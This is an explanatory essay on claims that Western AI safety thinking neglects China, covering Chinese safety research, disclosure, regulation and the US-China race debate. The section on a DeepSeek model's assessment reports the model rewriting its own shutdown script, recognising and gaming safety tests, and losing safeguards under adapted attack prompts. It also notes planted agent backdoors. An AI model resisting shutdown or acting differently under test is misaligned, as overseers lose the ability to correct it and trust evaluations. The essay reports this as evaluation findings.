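# The critique that Western AI safety thinking knows too little about China

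## The critique and the people who make it

Several researchers in China and the United States argue that Western researchers, companies and officials pay too little attention to China and know little about what people there write and do in AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI governance is the making of rules for the technology. The critics also say that Westerners fall back on race framing, which treats AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins.

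The dispute matters in practice because Americans often bring up China when they argue against regulating AI or slowing it down. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the host described policy conversations at a conference in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff from leading AI developers. Many of the conversations started from the assumption that China will never slow its AI development, and some from the assumption that China does not care about safety. If those assumptions are false, much of the American policy argument rests on a mistake.

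### Concordia AI and Jeffrey Ding

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, had earlier been an outside adviser to OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Tse told Cognitive Revolution that Concordia sits on Chinese standard-setting committees, advises government bodies, helps leading AI labs write safety frameworks, and convenes experts from China and abroad. It also writes about China for foreign readers. It has published a yearly report on the state of AI safety in China since 2023, when Tse handed the first edition to other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

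Concordia therefore has several stakes in how foreigners see Chinese AI. The second edition of its report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It adds that no government funds the organisation and that none of the paid work related to the report. It does not name the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether they include developers whose safety work Concordia judges. This matters more now that Concordia also runs third-party evaluations (safety tests designed and run by a body other than the model's developer) and publishes the results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. If the public abroad believes Chinese developers take safety seriously, those developers benefit, and a Beijing organisation that brings the two sides together becomes more useful. As an adviser to Chinese regulators, Concordia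 also has reason to stay on good terms with them.

None of this makes Concordia's findings wrong. The 2024 report includes judgements that Chinese developers would not have welcomed, such as that DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, lacked concrete safety measures. Concordia also learned much of what it knows by working closely with the people it describes.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has written the newsletter ChinAI since 2018. It translates Chinese writing on AI into English and had reached issue 360 by May 2026. A biography at ChinaFile put its readership at more than 14,000 subscribers. All of them get the same text, and payment is voluntary. Ding's stake is smaller than Concordia's and different in kind. A translator's work is more valuable when his readers can find out less for themselves. He also defends the scholarly thesis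 that observers misjudge a country's technological strength when they count inventions and neglect diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use across an economy or an army. By that measure China looks weaker than its research output suggests, so his theory leads him to look for ways the West overrates China.

The two critics are also correcting different errors. Concordia says Western readers underrate China's caution, while Ding has mostly said they overrate its capability. Both can be right, but evidence for one claim does not support the other.

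### Three claims that travel together

People who repeat the critique tend to treat three claims as one: that Westerners wrongly believe China does not care about AI safety, that they default to race framing, and that they do both because so little Chinese writing reaches them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia combined the first two in one sentence on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), saying that some influential voices had framed AI as a zero-sum competition and argued that China "does not care or is unlikely to act" on the risks. But one claim can easily be true without the others. For example, an American official may grant that Chinese scientists worry about AI and still want the United States to win.

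Tse (2025) gave the charge about indifference its sharpest form in a Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*. He objects to an argument that he thinks "pervades U.S. policy and tech circles". According to this argument, China does not put safety first, and regulation would slow American companies and let China pass them, so racing ahead, even recklessly, is the safer bet. Tse disputes the premise about China by listing official warnings, mandatory checks before release and rising counts of safety papers. He also argues that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition of speed, in the way that a driver needs working brakes before accelerating. He regrets that the two governments had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024, but Concordia AI has since reported the launch of a new dialogue between them in May 2026.

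If Tse is right that Chinese developers are not careless about safety, one reason for racing disappears, but others remain. Anyone who fears what the Chinese government would do with a lead in AI still has a reason to race. The reasoning Tse attacks is also weak even if Chinese developers are careless, because if the danger is loss of control, a second reckless developer adds to it whatever the first is doing. The facts about Chinese safety work are important, but they matter less to the argument than either Tse or his opponents tend to assume.

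The claim that China does not care about AI risk is easily confused with the claim that it would not slow down. Alvin Wang Graylin, another critic, disputes the second. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he called the belief that China would press on if the United States eased off one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field. Proof of Chinese concern would not settle that question, because a government can worry about the risks and still press on for fear of falling behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who works from Chinese-language sources, wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about extreme risks was spreading among Chinese scientists and officials. But he judged that Chinese leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

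The claim about causes has the least support in the critics' own words. In the first edition of its report, in October 2023, Concordia wrote that international understanding of Chinese thought and action on AI safety remained "limited", and offered the report as a way to close the gap. Concordia did not say why the gap existed, but believed that nobody had tried to map the whole field before, which points to a shortage of material as much as to a lack of curiosity. Ding had named a possible cause four years earlier, an "asymmetrical understanding" between the two communities, in an article summarised in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). This is language asymmetry, in which Chinese readers follow English-language AI writing far more closely than English-language readers follow Chinese. But the Western error Ding listed alongside it was an inflated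 view of Chinese capabilities, which is not the error Tse complains of.

Ding's fullest statement on Western misconceptions is *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, published in Asterisk magazine in June 2023. Asked which misconception annoyed him most, he chose the overestimation of China's AI. Prominent voices had called China's 2017 national AI plan a Sputnik moment. Observers had treated Wu Dao 2.0, a large Chinese model, as a sign of Chinese strength, although its makers released no paper or public interface. He estimated that Chinese labs had taken a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. These judgements concerned the models of that time, so they are weak evidence about the current gap between China and the United States.

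Ding's answers on safety in the interview could support either Tse or Tse's opponents. He pointed to Zhou Zhihua, a leading computer scientist at Nanjing University, who had argued in a Chinese professional journal that researchers should not touch "strong AI". Ding and a co-author had also looked at some twenty Chinese language models and found that about half came with a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of those sections dealt with bias and toxic content. But he thought that discussion of long-term safety was "not as robust and deep in China" as in Western countries.

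The interview also shows how quickly such knowledge goes out of date, even for Ding, who reads Chinese sources every week. He said he had not seen a Chinese paper that trained a large language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, but he warned that his review stopped in 2022. Four months after the interview, Concordia described variants of that method as the main way Chinese labs tried to make models behave as intended.

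None of these critics uses the word "insular" in the passages where they make their case, and it doesn't appear in the Asterisk interview. It is a slightly unfair summary of their view. Being insular means drawing on one's own language community for facts and ideas while knowing little of another's, so the word implies a habit and carries a hint of blame, while "limited" understanding describes only a state of knowledge.

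### Whom the critics have in mind

"The West" in this argument stands for at least three groups, and the charges fit them unevenly.

The charge of not knowing applies best to safety researchers, at least the rank and file. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, from which many Western safety researchers come, jskatt admitted to having spent very little time looking into alignment work in China (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The question came from a lack of knowledge rather than a belief that China was indifferent, and a Concordia analyst replied with a survey of the work there. The charge applies less well to scientists at the top of the field. Sheehan recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited Western scientists on AI risk, wrote a paper on extreme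 risks with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in 2023, and that Western and Chinese scientists have since signed joint statements on what AI developers must never do.

The researcher Alex Colville thinks this group now errs in the opposite direction. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he argued that Western policy researchers and AI developers had come to assume too readily that Chinese views were converging with their own. He named Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville, too, says Westerners know too little about China, but he thinks knowing more would make them warier.

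Clark's remark also matters because Anthropic is the clearest case of a company with a competitive stance. In *2028* (2026), a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China, Anthropic called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, arguing that powerful AI could serve repression and shift the balance of power. Ding attacked the paper in his newsletter as "dogma". But it is hard to accuse the company of racing because it thinks China is careless, since Clark, one of its founders, has said the opposite. The criticism of race framing therefore applies to Anthropic, while the criticism of assuming that China is indifferent to safety mostly does not. The reverse may be true of the engineers whom the podcast host met in Berkeley.

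Tse's main target is Washington, and both charges fit best there, though the evidence is impressionistic. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the same host estimated that the words "but China" end about half of all American arguments over AI policy. The estimate comes from hearing such arguments regularly, not from a count. In the Asterisk interview, Ding made the narrower complaint that policymakers measure the rivalry by the wrong numbers: patents, research budgets and elite scientists.

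### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) complicates this debate because it covers both "safety" and "security". Officials also use it for the control of political content. Concordia AI explains that in English, AI safety concerns the harm an AI system may do to the world, while AI security concerns protecting the system from attack. Concordia writes "safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either, and Ding does the same in his translations.

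In July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the official English translation, "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Sheehan notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that the Chinese word translated as "security" could equally have been translated as "safety". With "safety", Xi is asking how to stop automated decisions from hurting people, a question that any Western safety researcher would recognise, but with "security" he could be asking how a state protects itself against attack or subversion once algorithms take part in its decisions.

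Context sometimes makes clear what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of oversight for AI *anquan*. Sheehan observed that the clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and that the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale physical threats in mind, not censorship. By contrast, a 2025 set of standards from China's internet regulator names 31 risks under the heading of *anquan*, and Colville reports that violations of "core socialist values" head the list. "Controllable", another common term in Chinese policy papers, is just as ambiguous. According to Sheehan, it has meant the state's control over its own technology, humanity's control over AI, and the kind of control an engineer wants in a factory.

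### What evidence would bear on each claim

The charge about indifference makes two claims, one about what Westerners believe and one about what people in China do. Surveys or a systematic reading of speeches and policy papers could test the first, but a podcast host's recollections could not. Evidence on the second includes counts of safety papers, tests of how Chinese models behave, and official documents, once someone has worked out which sense of *anquan* they use. Actions that require a sacrifice should count for more than declarations. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at the British summit in 2023, but Sheehan points out that it placed no new requirements on signatories and that Beijing had other reasons to want to be included.

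Counting articles could show how common it is to frame AI as a race, but not whether that framing is mistaken. That depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive, whether invention or diffusion matters more to national power, and how each government would respond if the other held back. Historical cases help more with these questions of theory and strategy than article counts do.

Even a complete record of who translates, cites and meets whom would establish only the asymmetry, not that it causes the errors. To establish the cause, one would have to compare Westerners who read Chinese sources with those who do not, and find that the readers think differently about Chinese safety work and about the race. The first available comparison is not encouraging for the critics, since Sheehan and Colville both work from Chinese documents but disagree about what Chinese officials mean by safety.

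## What counts, documents and tests show about Chinese safety work

People who say that China does not care about AI safety are grouping together researchers, companies and officials, who have different jobs. A professor in Beijing may study deceptive models while a nearby company releases a model that no outsider has examined, and the official who approves the release may care most about what the model will say about Taiwan. Published papers are evidence about the researchers, official documents about the officials, and safety disclosures and model tests about the companies.

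### Papers

One of Tse's arguments was that Chinese researchers are writing a growing number of papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In its 2024 report, his own organisation, Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous half-year, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. For the July 2026 edition, it counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

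The early figures are averages and the later ones are for single months, which conference deadlines can push up or down. So "nearly fourfold in two years" is only a rough description of the growth, and the rise from 36 to 57 is even less reliable because it compares two single months. But the upward trend is probably real. If researchers were still writing an average of 15 papers a month, both June 2025 and April 2026 would have to be unusually high.

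For the 2024 report, Concordia counted only papers and preprints that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI models for scientific research. It acknowledges that this leaves out many safety papers on smaller models, so the totals are too low. Leaving them out may also make the growth rate too high. As large models became cheaper to work with, researchers who had tested their ideas on small models could switch to large ones, and their papers would then be counted even though their interest in safety had not changed.

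"Chinese" is a loose category here too. The 11 leading groups that Concordia identified in 2024 included Microsoft's research lab in Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant work came from researchers in the United States.

The subjects of the papers are better evidence than their number. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness in language models. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, wrote more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. A group at Peking University planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop on the web, to see whether an attacker could take them over. A Western safety researcher would recognise all of this as the same field. Concordia found much less work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, but said this was partly because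 it had excluded small models.

China's total output of AI papers has grown, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, so the tally's 57 safety papers a month could be a rising or a falling share of the total. The safety papers also come mostly from people who do not release products. Of the 28 key groups in Concordia's 2026 report, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab alone contributed to about a tenth of the papers. Independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to the writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes. The tally is therefore good evidence against the claim that Chinese scientists ignore the risks, but weak evidence about the companies that build the models.

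### What companies disclose

The evidence on companies is much less favourable. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results that it could match to a particular model for 31 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine releases had these results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no test results for the specific model.

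Companies could have run tests without publishing them, as the Reuters report notes. Some certainly did, because Chinese law requires developers to pass an official check before they offer a chatbot to the public. But unpublished tests do not help outsiders judge whether a model is safe, and they give foreign sceptics no reason to change their minds.

The 3.6% figure also depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so most of the 857 releases must be minor versions, many of them years old and unable to do much harm. A count of each company's best models over the past year would be a better measure of present practice. This objection applies less to the number of releases that had results at launch, which was nine. Even if all nine were flagship models, the companies would have averaged one such release each in more than five years.

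Nobody seems to have counted Western releases in the same way, so the 3.6% cannot show whether Chinese companies are worse than Western ones. The Stanford index, as Blockport summarises it, found that most frontier models, including American ones, come without standardised measures of safety.

Expert grading gives a rough ranking instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which reviewers assess leading developers' safety practices, had no Chinese company in its top three. But the reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. They judged that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, more transparent than its Chinese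 peers. The best Western companies therefore appear to do more than any Chinese one, but the order further down is uncertain.

There are recent signs of change. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights are a model's trained parameters. Once a developer publishes them, as many Chinese developers do, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Two weeks is a short delay, but it put Z.ai at some disadvantage in a fast market. In the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) claims only that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a "sideshow",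 which concedes a good deal to those who say that the industry has treated it as one.

### Official documents

Tse's case about the Chinese government rests on a list of actions. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping warned of unprecedented risks. The national emergency response plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators also took more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products off the market.

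In February 2025, leading Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. That July, the association hosted a plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, the conference's first, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

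TC260, which writes China's main technical standards for AI safety, is probably the body that matters most for companies. It issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. *AI Safety in China* describes a working group solely for AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, which contributes to a tenth of the safety papers. He used the group's first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Also in September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

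Official concern of this kind has so far created few obligations. A framework takes effect through the standards that TC260 writes afterwards. In the spring of 2026, more than half a year after the framework's second version, TC260 had still not updated its plan for those standards. Its priorities for the year included AI agents, data security and chatbots that imitate people, but did not mention loss of control by name. Guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, as an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* noted. According to *AI Safety in China*, one major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

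State testing has the same gap between plan and practice. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the list of risks its safety benchmark should cover. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, and CAICT has tended to publish results without naming the models, so buyers can't use them to avoid models that did badly. When the authorities began work on a safety benchmark in July, they addressed more everyday concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

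Most of these shortcomings come from Concordia's own newsletter. Given Concordia's stakes, its reports of weak follow-through deserve more trust than its praise.

Leaders' statements call for the same caution. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Xi said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must remain under human control, but that same month his foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

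### How much of it is political control

Alex Colville of the China Media Project has a more basic objection to evidence of this sort. He argues that much of what Chinese officials call AI safety is control of political content. His main evidence is the internet regulator's standards, which cover 31 risks, with the political ones at the top. To comply, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. A company must file its model with the regulator and meet the standards before it can legally launch the model in China.

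Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for the preservation of Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised the government's work and named no programme. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with official initiatives. A few questions to three models are a small sample, but they are enough to show that political control affects the finished product, even when the user writes in English.

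The objection is much stronger against some Chinese safety measures than others, and strongest against the mandatory checks before release, which Tse cites as proof of seriousness. Those checks do cover some risks that any country would recognise, as Colville accepts, but they put political security first. The 3,500 non-compliant products are poor evidence for either side. Chinese rules cover political speech as well as fraud and dangerous advice, so the total is uninformative until someone sorts the cases by the rule broken. The Politburo session is ambiguous because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The emergency plan is better evidence of concern about safety, since it lists AI alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, which are not problems of political speech.

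The objection largely doesn't apply to the safety association, the frontier part of CAICT's benchmark, or the regulator's warning about loss of control and biology. It applies to almost none of the papers in Concordia's count, although Shanghai AI Lab has published one benchmark that tests models for "Chinese values, such as harmony" along with harmlessness.

The rules that legally bind companies are mostly about content, while the documents that deal with weapons, deception and loss of control are mostly non-binding. Neither Tse nor Colville quite describes this pattern. Incident reporting is a partial exception, since the law requires it and it can serve either purpose.

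Colville also draws an inference that seems too strong. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took as a sign that they agreed with Western developers about catastrophic risks. Colville concludes that the companies probably understood the pledge in the Party's sense, because ten of them had contributed to the political standards. But companies in China have little choice about helping the regulator, and engineers who write censorship rules can also worry about runaway agents.

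People who want stricter safety rules can take some comfort from the filing system. The Chinese state can already make every developer test a model before launch and keep it off the market if it fails, so the legal powers needed for frontier testing exist. But the current tests rely on a bank of questions with forbidden answers, which cannot show whether a model can help to build a weapon. Regulators would need quite different tests and people to run them.

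### Testing a DeepSeek model

Tests of models avoid the ambiguity of words, because a model either helps with an attack or doesn't. The most detailed recent example is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor, with GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, and with one American model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It ran the tests with and without guardrails, the extra layers of protection around a model.

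In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It can help a user find and exploit security flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology benchmarks it scores above an expert or non-expert human baseline, and it may make laboratory troubleshooting easier for someone without the training. These results are not evidence of caution by DeepSeek, since a model can be less dangerous simply because it is less capable. Concordia points out that low capability does not guarantee low risk once people start using a model.

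The results on safeguards are better evidence of effort. The new version is substantially safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails it performs as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. But when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its refusals, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without guardrails, and it then breaks safety rules much more often. It also remains clearly more likely than the other models to produce persuasion on harmful topics.

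In the most striking results, the model rewrote the script that was about to shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Read literally, this means the model resists being switched off, which is a small-scale version of the loss of control that some people worry about.

Concordia found that the DeepSeek model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown test, and urges care with the results. The 40% figure may be too high if the model sabotaged the script because it took the situation for fiction with nothing at stake, or too low if it behaved better because it suspected a test. Other Chinese models have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly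 as often as American models.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. According to Concordia, the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, and a company would be unlikely to choose to advertise the shutdown figures. An evaluator that earns part of its income from commissions is still dependent on developers to a lesser degree, because it wants them to hire it again. But DeepSeek paid an organisation that had criticised one of its earlier models and let it publish the results, which is some of the better evidence that a Chinese developer has changed its behaviour.

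Testing outside China provides a partial check. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The assessment can't confirm the DeepSeek results because it covers a different company's model, but an American agency with no reason to flatter a Chinese developer also stopped short of calling it reckless. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its regular monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

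The DeepSeek assessment came too late for SemiAnalysis's audit, which ended in mid-September, and might not have improved the audit's strictest figure anyway. The 0813 in the model's name appears to stand for 13 August. If it does, the model had been available for more than three months before people could read how it behaved when someone tried to turn it off.

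## The argument over treating AI as a US–China race

The record of Chinese safety work does not settle whether it is right to describe AI as a US–China race. The dispute mixes two separate questions. The first is whether the United States and China are racing, and towards what. The second is whether the Westerners who say they are racing know much about China. An American official who has read no Chinese policy could be right about the race when someone who reads Chinese every day is wrong.

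### Where the objection comes from

Western scholars objected to race talk almost as soon as it began. China published its national AI plan in 2017, and American technology and defence circles took it as a challenge. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), drafted that November, warned that a race, or even talk of one, could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The paper granted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced wish to lead the world in AI.

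By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, calling the race a "dangerous fiction". His argument, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. He says the existing race is mostly among American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denied that such a race had started, but accepted that some people believed it had.

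*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, examines who brought the race story to Washington. It reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. When California considered mandatory safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

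The article's author co-wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for him. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for two of the research centres that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

This history explains why the argument is so common in Washington, but people who stand to gain from an argument sometimes tell the truth, and Transformer accepts that some of them believe what they say. Chinese commentators also question their opponents' motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that Anthropic has gone outside its field and points to its hiring of geopolitical analysts, which has no bearing on whether its analysis is right. People who describe AI as a race also disagree about policy.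 Anthropic wants to keep American chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* gives reasons that do not depend on who profits. One is that authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, which limits repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale, and fears that a Chinese lead would make such methods cheaper and spread them abroad.

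The military argument concerns how quickly new AI abilities could be put to military use. The Chinese army is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects a new ability to reach the field "in weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software flaws and chain them together by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

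Anthropic believes that access to chips determines which country leads in AI. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American models are at least several months ahead, and Anthropic thinks Chinese labs stay that close only because they smuggle chips, rent them in data centres abroad, and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the United States stopped all three, the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transformative. The lead would then compound, because labs can use better models to build the next ones.

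Anthropic thinks a lead would also make AI safer. Companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country that is well ahead is freer to take precautions and has more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and acknowledges that more and more Chinese researchers worry about the risks. Its argument therefore holds despite the objection in Tse's op-ed.

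Anthropic warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. But it still frames AI as a race, since it offers only two scenarios, one in which democracies set the rules and one in which authoritarian governments do, and ends by hoping that democracies will be "winning in 2028".

### Ding's reply

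Ding lists seven assumptions in the paper that he considers unfounded. For instance, he objects that the paper presents only two possible futures, and points out that Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model. He concedes "some validity" to the fear that the Chinese state would get early access to a model like Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require it. His critique depends mostly on four other points.

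Ding objects that the two-year window keeps moving. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later the company expected it by 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The date matters because the drawbacks of export controls appear late. The controls push China to build its own chip industry, which later controls could not restrict. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, those drawbacks matter more and the benefits less. But a forecast slipping by a year or two is poor evidence that AI will take that long.

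Ding bases his view of military diffusion on his research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used in almost every industry. They took a long time to spread. Electrification changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular weapons. Anthropic's "weeks" comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become that short, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

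He also cites a recent case in which three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand. Their work shifted to designing environments and feedback for AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". If a team of three had to reorganise that much, an army will need years to adapt.

The third point, about adoption, is the only one of the four that depends mainly on facts about China. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but China gains the advantage by putting them to use faster. Ding responds that China has what he calls a diffusion deficit. China has strong cloud computing companies, yet its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. He also finds that, contrary to what many Americans assume, China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently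 between its military and civilian industries.

This is good evidence against the idea that an authoritarian state can simply order its economy to adopt AI. But Ding makes the assumption sound firmer than it was, since Anthropic wrote only that China could gain an advantage *if* it adopted faster. Chinese firms may also adopt AI more readily than they did cloud computing, which is an older technology. Lee reports that the government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though targets are little evidence of actual adoption.

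A reader commented under Ding's post that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This is a little unfair, because Ding uses the OpenAI example to answer that objection. But the objection has become somewhat stronger since. Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that by June 2026 Anthropic was saying its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. This is a company's claim about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be.

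The history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve, because electric motors did not design better electric motors. If Anthropic is right about Mythos, that weakens Ding's case against short timelines more than his case about armies. An AI company builds the tool itself and does most of its work on computers, while an army has to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and test systems in conditions where mistakes kill people. For logistics, transport and most weapons, Ding's slow timetable still looks more likely than Anthropic's timetable of weeks.

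Cyberattacks are different because the model itself provides most of the capability. A government with skilled hackers could use a better model almost at once, without a large reorganisation. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He notes that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to look for flaws and found that much of their software was already fairly robust. This bears on who benefits from AI, but it doesn't address how quickly a government could use it.

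### Does a lead make developers safer?

Ding's fourth point is that a large American lead does not necessarily produce safer outcomes. He supports it with a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI works without disaster equals its safety level.

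A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind which side wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

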